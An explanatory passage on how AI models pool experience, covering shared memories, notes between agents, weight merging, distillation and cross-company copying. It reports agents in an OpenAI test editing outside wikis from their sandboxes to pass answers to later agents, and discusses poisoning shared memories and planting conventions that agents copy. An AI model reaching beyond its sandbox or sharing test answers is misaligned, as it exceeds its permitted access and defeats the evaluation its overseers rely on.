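Much of the experience that would help other copies belongs to other people or companies. A session may contain medical details or a company's unreleased code, and a model trained on it might memorise a passage and repeat it to a stranger. Removing names doesn't always help, because the useful lesson may be the secret, such as how a manufacturer gets a difficult process to work. Many business customers therefore have contracts that forbid the developer to train on their data. A memory store or skill file can stay inside the customer's systems, which protects the secret but keeps the lesson from other customers' copies.

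Any route that accepts material from outsiders can also let in bad material. Users could coordinate to reward wrong answers, or plant a false rule in a shared memory. The system Tablan and colleagues tested filters out malicious and low-value entries, but they did not test it against an attacker. A false rule in a text store is fairly easy to find and delete, but a developer that discovers poisoned data after retraining may have to go back to an earlier checkpoint and lose the good updates too.

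### Notes between agents as a kind of culture

Models can use each other's written notes even when their different designs prevent them from sharing weights. Tablan and colleagues gave each of their two models the rules the other had written. Mistral Large's success rate rose from 6.4 to 28.9 percent, higher than it had reached with its own rules. Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 24.8 to 31.4 percent, even though a much weaker model had written the rules.

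The notes, like human teaching, passed on only part of the skill. The reader succeeded in about 31 percent of attempts at requests that the writer had solved but the reader never had. The reader has to find the note, understand it and recognise when it applies. People can read and correct such notes, which nobody can easily do with weights.

Before researchers tried this with language models, *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) studied cultural accumulation in much simpler reinforcement-learning agents. The agents had to work out a hidden sequence of digits, visit goals in an unknown order, or find a short route between cities they could not fully see. Each agent had several trials, and its chance of seeing the best agent of the previous generation at any moment fell from 100 percent in the first trial to zero in the last. It could therefore imitate at first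 but had to manage alone by the end.

In one version of their experiment, Cook and colleagues kept the weights fixed and let agents adapt through their short-term memory. In another, they trained every generation from random weights. Performance improved over the generations in both versions, and the last generation did better than a single agent with the same total experience. Tessler's chains of video game players, by contrast, had only matched solo players. However, Cook and colleagues helped their agents by choosing the best one for the next generation to watch. In the version with fixed weights, they had also first trained the agents alongside an expert that could see hidden information.

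In 2026, language-model agents began passing notes to one another without an experimenter arranging it. Thousands of agents were taking a timed OpenAI test that required figures from public statistics websites. They found that they could edit a few small German wikis from inside their sandboxes, the restricted environments they ran in. An agent that had reached the fourth question wrote down the questions and its answers so that an agent still on the second could prepare. Each agent ran for only an hour or two and remembered nothing afterwards.

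De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analysed the public record of these edits that other researchers released in September. They looked at where 1,201 accounts wrote, what they called themselves and how they worded their messages. In each case, an agent's chance of choosing an option was close to that option's share of what the agent could see. If two in ten recent usernames contained "Scout", about two in ten newcomers used it too. A simulation in which newcomers copied 93 percent of the pieces of their names from recent arrivals and invented the rest produced 252 different pieces, close to the 256 that the real agents used. Researchers have used the same kind of model to explain fashions in baby names.

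In Henrich's model, skill accumulates because learners pick out the best practitioner, whereas the wiki simulations take no account of quality. But one username or abbreviation is about as good as another, so the study doesn't show whether the agents could tell right answers from wrong ones.

It does show how easily an outsider could influence such a group. A human community usually includes people who remember how things were done before, but these agents could learn the wiki's customs only from what was on the page. Without access to the agents' weights, someone who wrote there at a quiet moment could set the convention for the next arrivals. De Marzo and colleagues think new procedures and claims about the right answer would be easiest to plant, because the agents have no habits of their own that conflict with them.

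## Merging separately trained models

Owners of separately trained copies of a model can try to merge them by combining their weights arithmetically. This requires no further training and no access to the data each copy was trained on. For example, a hospital and a law firm could each fine-tune a copy of the same model on private records, and a third party could average the two copies' weights to get one model with some of both skills.

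Specialists may train separately for thousands of updates before anyone merges them, unlike copies that pool their updates during training. Averaging them still works surprisingly often, but it usually weakens each specialist's skill, and some merged models do worse than the model the specialists started from.

### Why averaging weights can work

A network's weights work together, so the midpoint between two good networks could easily be useless. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, describe the usual test. Researchers draw a straight line from one model's weights, θ₁, to the other's, θ₂, and measure the loss along it:

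θ(a) = (1 − a)·θ₁ + a·θ₂

Setting a to 0 gives the first model, 1 gives the second and ½ gives the plain average. The loss barrier is how far the loss rises along the line above that of the worse model:

barrier = max L(θ(a)) − max(L(θ₁), L(θ₂))

The first maximum is over all values of a from 0 to 1. If the barrier is close to zero, the two models lie in one connected region of low loss, and their average should predict about as well as they do.

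Models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint usually pass this test, partly because fine-tuning doesn't move the weights far. The survey gives a limit on how much averaging can hurt:

L(average) − ½[L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)] ≤ (s/8)·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

Here s is the sharpest curvature of the loss and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights. Doubling that distance quadruples the possible damage.

Averaging the weights of models trained from different random starting weights usually fails, even if the models do the same job equally well. One reason is that a network's hidden units, which do its internal calculations, come in no particular order. Suppose a network passes its input x through two hidden units. The first multiplies by 1 on the way in and by 1 on the way out, and the second multiplies by −1 both times. Each contributes x, so the output is 2x. Another network has the same two units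 in the opposite order and also outputs 2x. Averaging the two networks position by position makes every weight zero, so the merged network outputs 0 for any input.

In a network with H hidden layers of n units each, the units can be reordered within their layers, along with their connections, in (n!)^H ways without changing the output. Two separate training runs will therefore hardly ever produce the same order. Copies fine-tuned from a shared checkpoint start with the same order, and each unit keeps roughly the same role in every copy. Software can try to align separately trained networks by reordering their units, but their internal signals may still not match.

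### Task vectors, TIES and DARE

Most merging methods work with task vectors. A specialist's task vector is what fine-tuning changed, its weights θ minus the starting weights θ₀:

τ = θ − θ₀

To merge K specialists, a developer adds their task vectors to the starting weights:

θ_merged = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_K)

λ sets the strength of the change. If λ is 1/K, the result is the plain average of the specialists' weights. Choosing λ by experiment gives the method known as task arithmetic.

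The table shows a made-up case in which three specialists have each changed three weights.

| | Mathematics | Code | Law | Plain average | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Second weight | +0.9 | −0.7 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| Third weight | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.9 | +0.3 | +0.9 |

The specialists all changed the first weight in much the same way, so averaging works well there. The mathematics and code specialists changed the second weight in opposite directions, and their changes nearly cancel. Only the law specialist changed the third weight much, and averaging keeps a third of its +0.9 change. Raising λ to 1 would restore the full change but would also move the first weight by 1.5, far more than any specialist moved it.

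*From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (Horoi, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) describes two popular methods that alter the task vectors before merging them. One of them, TIES, drops the smallest changes in each vector (here, the smallest of the three). For each weight, it then adds up the remaining positive and negative changes separately, keeps the sign with the larger total, and averages only the changes with that sign. In the example, law gets its full change to the third weight. The second weight can have only one value, and moving it by +0.9 suits mathematics but is worse for code than the plain average.

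DARE deletes a random share p of the changes that fine-tuning made to a model's weights and divides the rest by 1 − p, so each change keeps its size on average. When p is 0.9, a change of +0.9 becomes +9 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. Two specialist models' changes to the same weight then both survive only 1 percent of the time, so they rarely conflict. The drawback is that the surviving changes are ten times larger.

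### How much each extra specialist adds

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, measured the benefit of merging more specialists. They started from seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. From each they fine-tuned specialists in nine subjects: five branches of mathematics, three sciences, and programming. They built 10,866 merged models with four methods, including TIES and DARE, and averaged the loss over different choices of k specialists. One formula fitted the results closely:

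L(N, k) = L* + B/N^β + (A/N^γ)/(k + b)

N is the number of weights, and L*, B, β, A, γ and b are constants that the team estimated. The first two terms add up to a floor on the loss, which is lower for larger models. The last term is the extra loss from merging only k specialists, and it shrinks roughly as 1/k because b is small.

A single weight shows where the 1/k comes from. Suppose the loss is ½h(w − w*)², where w* is the best value of the weight and h sets how sharply the loss rises on either side. Each specialist moves the weight from w₀ by a shared amount μ, plus a deviation of its own with variance σ². Averaging k specialists leaves the shared part alone and divides the variance by k. The expected loss is then

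½h(w₀ + μ − w*)² + ½hσ²/k

The first part is the minimum, and the second shrinks as k grows. Merging more specialists therefore brings the model closer to what they have in common but dilutes what only one of them learned.

For the model with 32 billion weights, the average loss fell from 0.493 with one specialist to 0.430 with nine. If b is zero, those two figures imply a floor of 0.422 and the losses below.

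| Specialists merged | Loss according to the formula | Saving from the last one added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.493 | |
| 2 | 0.458 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 0.446 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 0.436 | 0.0035 |
| 6 | 0.434 | 0.0024 |
| 9 | 0.430 | 0.0010 |
| Unlimited | 0.422 | |

The sixth specialist adds a fifteenth as much gain as the second. Once five are merged, the other four add only 0.006, and once six are merged, the other three add 0.004. By this calculation, five specialists bring 90 percent of the gain from nine, and six bring 94 percent. The measured shares were slightly lower, with medians across subjects and model sizes of 85 percent for five specialists and 90 percent for six.

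Model size mattered much more than the choice of merging method, which made little difference once there were about eight specialists. With nine specialists, the loss was 0.739 for the smallest model and 0.430 for the one with 32 billion weights. Merging also takes very little computing. Combining nine specialists took less than 50 minutes on one chip, even at 72 billion weights.

The rule of five or six may partly reflect the size of the pool of specialists. Wang and colleagues also merged specialists in 16 subjects, including Korean, medicine and the programming language Java, using a Llama model from Meta with 3 billion weights. The loss fell from 0.777 with two specialists to 0.705 with six and 0.644 with all sixteen, so nearly half of the improvement came after the sixth.

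### Merging collapse

A falling average loss doesn't guarantee that each specialist's skill survives. In March 2026, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, compared merged models with each specialist on its own task:

merging loss = (merged model's score ÷ specialist's score − 1) × 100%

In one study, researchers merged 25 random groups of eight specialists, drawn from 64 that other researchers had fine-tuned from Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. The specialists covered a wide range of tasks, and the score measured how closely a model's text overlapped with a reference answer. In about two thirds of the groups, the largest drop in score was over 30 percent. Only one group stayed within 10 percent of the original specialists' scores.

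The damage varies widely between tasks. The team also merged eight specialists trained on GLUE, an older set of language tests. With plain averaging of Qwen2.5 models of 7 billion weights, accuracy at judging whether a film review is positive fell only from 96.0 to 94.5 percent. Accuracy at spotting duplicate questions fell from 88.0 to 63.2 percent. On WNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, it fell from 78.9 to 19.7 percent. Guessing would get about half of those right, so something besides lost skill probably lowered the score. The merged model may have reversed its answers or given them in a form that the scoring didn't accept.

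Cao and colleagues conclude that collapse depends on the tasks and hardly at all on the merging method. Their statistical tests support this, since plain averaging and task arithmetic failed on much the same tasks. But DARE lost an average of 63 percent on those Qwen models, against 17 percent for plain averaging, so a poor choice of method can make the losses worse.

Specialists tended to merge badly when the same input produced very different hidden states, the numbers inside a network as it processes an input. These differences predicted the outcome much better than conflicts between the models' weight changes did. In one group merged with TIES, replacing the worst-matched task with a more compatible one cut the worst loss from 71 to 18 percent.

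The paper also proves a limit. Let d(i, j)² be the average squared distance between the hidden states of specialists i and j on the same inputs, and let Δ be the largest d between any two of them. Let δ be the merged model's average squared distance from the specialist it matches worst. Then

δ ≥ Δ²/4

The reason is simple geometry. If two specialists are 10 units apart, no merged model can be less than 5 units from both, so its squared distance from at least one of them is 25 or more. If hidden states mix in the same proportions as the weights, some weighted average can keep δ below Δ²/2. (The paper's introduction presents a figure close to this as the lower limit, but the proof supports Δ²/4.)

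This limits how well one model can imitate all the specialists' internal workings, which isn't quite the same as having all their skills. A single model trained on all eight tasks might solve them with hidden states unlike those of any specialist. Merging is harder because it can use only the specialists' existing solutions.

### Why loss can fall while skills collapse

The two teams evaluated merged models differently. Wang's team averaged the loss over related kinds of reasoning and compared a merge of many specialists with a merge of few. With only one specialist, eight of the nine subjects have no specialist, so adding more can improve the average a lot. Cao's team evaluated dissimilar tasks separately and compared the merged model with the best available specialist for each.

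Wang and colleagues found both effects when they merged five specialists based on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, covering skills such as mathematics, code and safety. The average score over all the tests rose from 41.1 percent for a single specialist to 46.9 percent for the merge of five. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the best specialist scored 83.5 percent and the merged model 67.9 percent. On harder competition problems, the score fell from 46.8 to 27.2 percent, a loss of 42 percent by Cao's measure.

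Wang's nine main specialists also had more in common before merging. The team trained them all with the same settings, on worked solutions written by one model, DeepSeek-R1. Much of what each specialist learned about setting out a solution would therefore help the others, which makes the shared part μ large. Specialists in unrelated tasks share less, so averaging them preserves less of what they learned.

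### Specialists that train longer merge worse

Training specialist models for longer can make them more accurate individually but less accurate once merged. Horoi and colleagues fine-tuned T5-Base, a small language model from Google, on seven language tasks and merged the resulting specialists after different amounts of training. As training increased from 256 to 2,048 updates, the specialists' average accuracy rose from 78.2 to 81.9 percent. The merged models' accuracy fell by 2.4 to 4.6 points with every merging method except plain averaging, which did poorly overall. The pattern was similar for image-recognition specialists.

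The team's explanation is that late training is spent mostly on a few hard examples. In the image tasks, the hardest tenth of examples accounted for over half the loss remaining after the first 100 updates. Specialists memorise many of these examples through weight changes that are useful for little else, and merging tends to erase those changes. Of the examples that the specialists got right and the merged models got wrong, more than half were among the hardest 30 percent. Still, the hardest examples do teach something useful, because leaving them out of training made the merged models worse.

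Stopping training earlier improved both the specialists and the merged model. The team ended each language specialist's training once its accuracy on held-out examples stopped improving, which took 485 updates on average. These specialists reached 82.3 percent, slightly more than after 2,048 updates, and merging them by task arithmetic gave 75.0 percent instead of 70.1.

A developer can therefore avoid much of the problem when the extra training adds nothing useful, but this is harder when the specialist's value depends on long training. A model that learns slowly may need a great deal of data to master the unusual cases in a field, and merging seems most likely to lose its skill at those cases.

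### Predicting a collapse

Building and testing every combination is expensive, so a warning before merging would be useful. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, calculate one from the task vectors alone. They define interference at each weight as the variance of the specialists' changes. In the example with mathematics, code and law, it is 0.007 for the first weight, 0.43 for the second and 0.19 for the third. The third is fairly high even though no two large changes conflict, because one specialist moved the weight and the others left it nearly alone. The score for a whole merge is

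score = c·√(Ī/K)

Ī is the average interference over the weights, K is the number of specialists, and c is the factor by which the developer scales the averaged task vector.

The team examined 22 merges from four model families. Seven were destructive, meaning they fell more than 10 points below the base model on general tests or became very bad at predicting text. The other 15 did about as well as the base model or better. The score exceeded a fixed threshold in five of the seven destructive merges and in none of the harmless ones. The team predicted 14 outcomes in advance and got 12 right.

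Both wrong predictions were destructive merges that scored below the threshold, so a low score does not guarantee a safe merge. One combined a programming model with its own instruction-following version. Their changes were so similar that they interfered little, yet the merged model scored 39.3, compared with 68.1 for the base model. Merging had put the weights roughly halfway between those of the base model and the programming model. Long further training may have moved the programming model out of the base model's low-loss region, in which case even a model with those halfway weights would perform poorly.

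Only four of the 15 harmless merges beat the base model by more than a point. However, the tests mostly covered general abilities, so they could have missed gains in the specialists' own fields.

The score also rises with training. Lee and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on Japanese web pages and another on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, merging them did no harm. Training on another billion tokens at five times the learning rate made both copies better in their own fields, but the score passed the threshold. The merged model then fell 20 points below the base model.

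Contrary to expectation, merges with more sign disagreement, the problem that TIES tries to solve, were less likely to be destructive. This also weakens part of Horoi's explanation, which relies on sign conflicts increasing as specialists train for longer. They do increase, but they may not cause the damage.

Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, tested the idea of interference directly, mainly on a model with 1.5 billion weights. For two task vectors, A and B, Zhu calculated the part of the merged model's hidden state that their separate effects do not explain:

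I = h_AB − h_A − h_B + h_0

h_AB is the hidden state with both task vectors added, h_A and h_B are the states with one of them, and h_0 is the base model's. If collapse came from the way the two changes interact, removing I while the model runs should help. It did not repair any of the collapsed models. The damage lay in the separate effect of each task vector, which suggests that a collapsing merge can fail even where its parts simply add up.

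### Repairing a collapse

Lee and colleagues also propose a fix called PRISM, which averages the task vectors and then shrinks every change towards zero by an amount based on the interference, so that only the largest changes remain. On the general tests, the base model scored 68.0, a plain merge of a mathematics specialist and a programming specialist scored 49.5, and a PRISM merge of the same two models scored 67.8.

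Most of that recovery comes from undoing the merge. PRISM kept about 0.1 percent of the changes, leaving an update only 2.2 percent as large as the plain average. The repaired model scored 30.2 percent on competition mathematics, compared with 53.6 percent for the specialist. It did somewhat better than the base model on programming tests, so a little of the specialist skill probably survived.

Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Not to Interfere*, train each specialist model further before merging, so that it answers as before on its own task but like the base model on the other specialists' tasks. In one test, a specialist in reading house numbers from photographs scored 97.6 percent. Adding the task vectors of seven other image specialists cut its score to 41.0 percent. Using retrained versions of those seven instead cut it only to 94.9 percent. The gains for language models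 were much smaller, at most 2.9 percent over the strongest existing methods.

This approach requires sample inputs from every task, though not the correct answers, and another round of training for each specialist model. The hospital and the law firm would have to share examples of their work or find acceptable substitutes. A developer with the specialist models, suitable inputs and enough computing power could instead skip merging and train a single new model on the specialists' outputs.

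## Teaching one model from another's outputs

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student never uses the teacher's weights, so unlike in merging, the two models don't need a shared starting point or the same design. Hinton co-wrote an influential 2015 paper on distilling neural networks, and he says mortal learners can pass on knowledge only through this kind of imitation. A teacher model has one advantage over a human teacher because its developer can read the probability it gives to every possible next word, as well as the word it chose.

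### What a teacher's probabilities add

Suppose a teacher and two students each continue the sentence "An animal with webbed feet and a flat bill is probably a". The made-up probabilities below cover four possible words.

| Next word | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| duck | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| goose | 15% | 25% | 5% |
| platypus | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| trout | 1% | 5% | 25% |

A textbook would give only the right answer, "duck". The usual training loss, −ln p(duck), is then 0.51 for both students, because both give "duck" a probability of 60 percent. But student B has a much worse grasp of animals, since it rates a trout five times as likely as a goose.

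Distillation compares the whole list of probabilities. One common loss, called the KL divergence, is

D(q‖p) = Σ q(v) · ln[q(v)/p(v)]

q(v) is the teacher's probability for word v, p(v) is the student's, and the sum covers every word in the vocabulary. The loss is zero only when the two lists agree exactly. It is 0.10 for student A and 0.33 for student B, so training corrects B more strongly and moves some of its probability from "trout" to "goose".

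Real vocabularies are much larger. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean model with a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, so an answer of 5,000 tokens comes with almost a billion teacher probabilities. Nearly all of these are close to zero, so together they contain far less information than a billion numbers could, but still more than the text alone.

### Correcting the student's own attempts

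The simplest way to distil a language model is to have the teacher write answers and fine-tune the student on them. The weakness of this method, as Zhang (2026) explains in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, is that the student always continues the teacher's text in training, but in use it continues its own, mistakes included. If the student has a 1 percent chance at each step of departing from what the teacher would have written, it has a 63 percent chance of doing so at least once in a hundred steps. After that, it may be continuing a kind of text that the teacher's answers never covered.

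In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer. The teacher then processes that answer and gives its probabilities for each token, based on everything the student had written up to that point. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The usual loss swaps p and q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) · ln[p(v)/q(v)]

This is the reverse KL divergence, which training averages over the tokens the student generates. In the example it is 0.13 for student A and 0.67 for student B. Student B's divergence is higher because it gives a 25 percent probability to a word that the teacher gives only 1 percent. The reverse version mainly penalises a student for producing words its teacher would be unlikely to produce, while the ordinary version mainly penalises it for giving too little probability to the teacher's likely words.

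Reinforcement learning also uses the student's own attempts, but it often gives a single reward for a whole answer, without identifying which of several thousand tokens was the mistake. On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token, but that feedback can be poor. Zhang notes that a teacher may be unreliable when it has to continue flawed or unfamiliar reasoning, and that a student can learn to match its teacher token by token without getting better at the task. Some systems save memory by comparing the teacher and student only on the token the student chose. A low score then makes that token less likely without showing what should replace it.

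### Distillation and human coaching

On-policy distillation resembles coaching. A tennis coach demonstrates a serve, but also watches the pupil serve and corrects mistakes. Morgan's toolmaking tutors similarly adjusted learners' grip.

A teacher model corrects the student model at every token, whereas a human coach picks one or two faults at a time because a pupil can't attend to more. The coach can also explain the fault and set an easier goal for a beginner. The teacher model's corrections are lists of probabilities for the next token, which contain no explanation and always train the student to continue the text as the teacher would.

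Human coaches often train athletes who become better than they ever were, but a student model that only learns to match its teacher is unlikely to surpass it. Upstage accepted this limit because it wanted only to match specialist models that were already strong. Adding a reward for correct answers could have allowed the student to surpass its teachers, but it would have required several attempts at each question, and the student might have exploited flaws in the reward.

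### DeepSeek-V4 and its teachers

Developers now use on-policy distillation to combine the skills of several specialist models in one student model. Skills such as mathematics and operating a computer often need different data and training methods, so it is hard to train one model on all of them together. A developer can instead train a specialist in each skill, then have the student answer practice questions in every subject while the specialist in that subject scores its answers.

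DeepSeek (2026) used this method for DeepSeek-V4, a family of models of which the largest has 1.6 trillion weights. For each subject, such as mathematics, programming, agent work or following instructions, the company fine-tuned a separate model on good examples. It then applied reinforcement learning with rewards designed for that subject. It also trained separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning, from quick replies to long deliberation. More than ten of these models then taught a single student, which minimised

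L = w₁·D(p‖q₁) + w₂·D(p‖q₂) + … + w_N·D(p‖q_N)

Here q₁ to q_N are the probabilities from the N teachers, and each w is the weight DeepSeek gave to the corresponding teacher. The student is meant to follow the mathematics teacher on mathematics problems and the programming teacher on programming problems.

For DeepSeek-V3.2, the company used reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks at this stage. It later replaced that step with distillation because, it says, mixed reinforcement learning and weight merging both often make a model worse, and distillation largely avoids the problem. DeepSeek gives no figures for how much worse in its description of the method. It says it compares probabilities over the whole vocabulary because estimates based on one chosen token, though they take less computation, vary so much that training often becomes unstable.

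Working with so many large teachers is mainly a storage problem. DeepSeek keeps their weights in central storage and loads them when needed. For each token, it saves the numbers from the teacher's final hidden layer and recalculates the probabilities from them, which avoids storing more than 100,000 probabilities. Upstage, which combined twelve specialists, found that these numbers took up 48 times less space than the probabilities. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with seven teachers, six trained with reinforcement learning and one with fine-tuning alone.

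### How much of the specialists' skill survives

These company reports describe a finished process and include little about when it fails. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, November 2026) compares many ways of combining the same six specialist models. The team, most of whom work at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, started from a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B that Kuaishou had trained further. The specialists covered instruction following, perception, business agent work, business understanding, general reasoning and domain-specific reasoning.

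Each specialist had gone through large-scale fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, which had moved it far from the starting model. Most earlier studies used specialists that had stayed close, and there even merging can recover most of what they learned. The team measured success by the recovery rate:

recovery = (S_model − S_start) ÷ (S_specialists − S_start) × 100%

S is the average score over the six skills, and S_specialists is the average of each specialist's score in its own skill. The starting model averaged 70.10 and the specialists 73.67, a gap of 3.57 points. Plain averaging of the weights raised the score to 70.96, a gain of 0.86 points, or 24.1 percent of the gap.

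| Method | Average score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' correct answers | 70.48 | 10.7% |
| Plain weight averaging | 70.96 | 24.1% |
| Matching probabilities on the specialists' answers | 70.96 | 24.2% |
| Basic multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 71.17 | 30.0% |
| TIES, the best weight merge | 71.61 | 42.3% |
| IM-MOPD, the strongest earlier distillation method | 72.95 | 79.8% |
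| New recipe, main stage | 73.36 | 91.3% |
| New recipe, complete | 73.57 | 97.0% |

Basic on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers, recovered less than TIES and left the student 3.6 points worse than the starting model at agent work.

The new recipe begins by averaging the weights of the starting model and all six specialists. The averaged model does worse than the starting model on general reasoning and agent work, but it is a better student because its predictions are closer to those of the specialists, which act as teachers. Liang and colleagues measured this by comparing the 32 tokens that each model rated most likely at each step. On general reasoning, the starting model shared 68.8 percent of them with the specialist, and the averaged model shared 75.3 percent. When the overlap is low, the teacher gives high probability to tokens that the student rates as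 very unlikely, so its corrections are hard to learn from. Without averaging, the main stage recovered 71.4 percent instead of 91.3.

The choice of questions also mattered. The team trained mostly on questions that a specialist got right and the starting model got wrong, and later repeated those the student still got wrong. Using random questions instead lowered recovery by 13.9 points, even though the student agreed more closely with its teachers. The specialist and the starting model probably already agreed on most random questions, so the student had little to learn from them.

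Removing either of two other parts of the recipe lowered recovery by about 30 points. The first part gives every teacher equal weight. Without it, subjects with long answers dominate, since reasoning answers averaged 5,500 tokens and perception answers only 1,100. The second is an extra teacher, a frozen copy of the averaged model, which keeps the student from losing skills it already has. Replacing the reverse KL divergence with the ordinary one lowered recovery even more, by 46.7 points.

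After 164 updates, general reasoning still lagged. The team averaged the student with the reasoning specialist and distilled for ten more updates, which brought recovery to 97.0 percent. The whole process took about 18 hours on 32 chips.

The recovery rate makes the improvement look larger than it is. The whole gap was 3.57 points, so the new recipe beat the strongest earlier method by only 0.62 points. Four of the six skills were tested entirely on Kuaishou's private benchmarks. A surplus in one skill can also hide a shortfall in another. The final model beat the perception specialist by 1.27 points, and without that surplus its overall recovery would be 91 percent. In each of the other five skills, it recovered between 84 and 97 percent of the specialist's gain.

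A second test used public models and data, and the gain to recover was larger. Five specialists, in medicine, law, finance, tool use and following instructions, raised the average score from 44.1 to 71.0. The recipe recovered 97.5 percent of that gain, compared with 94.1 percent for IM-MOPD and 26.1 percent for plain averaging. In medicine, it recovered only about 70 percent of the gain.

In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), Chang, Wu and colleagues had much more success with merging. They combined five specialist models trained in image-related skills, such as reading documents and finding items on a computer screen. Merging them with equal weights closed 74 percent of the gap between the original model and the best specialists, and 50 updates of distillation then raised this to about 91 percent. More elaborate ways of choosing questions or measuring the loss did not help.

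The specialists in that study probably had more in common, which makes them better suited to averaging. The original model scored 51.3 at finding items on a screen, and three of the four specialists in other subjects scored 60 or more on the same task. The advantage of starting from the merged model rather than the original also shrank with training, from 9.5 points to 3.3 after 50 updates.

Both teams combined specialists of the same size and design, as averaging requires, so it is unclear how much of their success would carry over to a student that is smaller than its teachers or built differently.

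### What limits a student

A small student model can store fewer facts than a large one. DeepSeek trained two versions of V4, with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion weights, on nearly the same amount of text. After pretraining, the smaller model scored 30.1 on a test of simple factual questions, and the larger one scored 55.2. After the same kind of post-training, the smaller model reached comparable results on reasoning when it could write at greater length, but it still scored lower on knowledge. A student can apparently learn a way of working more easily than it can store all of its teacher's knowledge.

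A teacher can also be too far ahead. *Distillation Scaling Laws* gives a formula for this in pretraining, where the student learns from the teacher's probabilities on ordinary text. In outline, *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) has

L_S = L_T + G(N_S, D_S, L_T)

The student's loss L_S equals the teacher's loss L_T plus a gap G, which depends on the student's size N_S, its training tokens D_S and the teacher's loss. The gap disappears if the student has unlimited size and data. For a student of limited size, a better teacher lowers L_T but can widen G. If a new teacher's loss is 0.10 lower but the gap grows by 0.15, the student's loss rises by 0.05.

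*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a longer training run can change which teacher is best, and that a large teacher uses computation that could have gone into training the student. The fitted formula applies to pretraining and may not hold for on-policy distillation.

This problem seems less serious when the student learns from worked solutions. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) looked for cases in which a weaker teacher produced better small students but lost that advantage with larger ones. It found some, but they varied between tasks. When one teacher was much better than the other at a task, its students usually did better too. On some tasks distillation didn't help, so the choice of teacher hardly mattered. A developer with a small student should probably try the strongest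 teacher first, and might also try shorter solutions, because very small models don't always benefit from long chains of reasoning.

Student models often need little data. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* reports that training on fewer than 920 examples notably improved a model's reasoning, and that it beat versions of the same model trained with reinforcement learning alone. The distilled model used logical connecting words far more often and considered problems from more angles. The examples probably show the student how to use what it learned in pretraining, since so few can't teach much mathematics. Kuaishou's student needed more data, about 42,000 new questions, and a second pass through them raised recovery in the main stage from 91.3 to 94.0 percent. Such small amounts can be enough partly because the teacher has already done the long trial and error.

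### Copying a rival through its public interface

A company can also distil a competitor's model by sending it many questions and training its own model on the replies. It can get access by paying or by getting round a ban. Public interfaces usually return text, with at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens, so the copier lacks much of the information that makes distillation effective between a company's own models. In Kuaishou's comparison, fine-tuning on correct answers recovered 10.7 percent of the specialists' gain, while matching full probabilities on the specialists' answers recovered 24.2 percent.

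Text is still very useful to a company that is further behind, because it can include worked solutions, code and complete records of how an agent used its tools. The company can ask the stronger model to grade the student model's attempts, which restores some of the benefit of on-policy training. Distilled text may also pass on hidden traits that nobody meant to copy.

American developers have repeatedly complained about other companies distilling their models without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic called distillation a legitimate method that developers routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models, but objected to copying that broke its terms of service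 and regional restrictions. Lawfare reports that Google and OpenAI made similar complaints in February, and that Anthropic later told American lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

The American government largely accepted these accounts. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told the Senate in April that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were using distillation to extract capabilities from American models. In September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) named six companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies say the companies used resellers to hide where requests came from and tried to extract the models' reasoning. They advise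 American developers to share intelligence and to subtly alter their models' replies to suspected copiers.

The Chinese Embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander", according to Lawfare. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He says distillation is common throughout the industry and accuses Anthropic of trying to hold back competitors. Neither point addresses the alleged fraudulent accounts.

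The public evidence is stronger on whether copying happened than on how much it contributed. Anthropic can count requests to its own servers, but it can't see how another company trained on the replies. The advisory says R1 came out in early 2025, yet it lists GPT-5, which wasn't released until August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 could have contributed only to later versions.

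The volume of copied text is also small compared with pretraining data. If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges contain 16 billion tokens, about a two-thousandth of the 33 trillion DeepSeek used to train its largest V4 model. The copied text could still matter a great deal in post-training, where a few hundred good examples can visibly change a model.

### Why open models trail by only months

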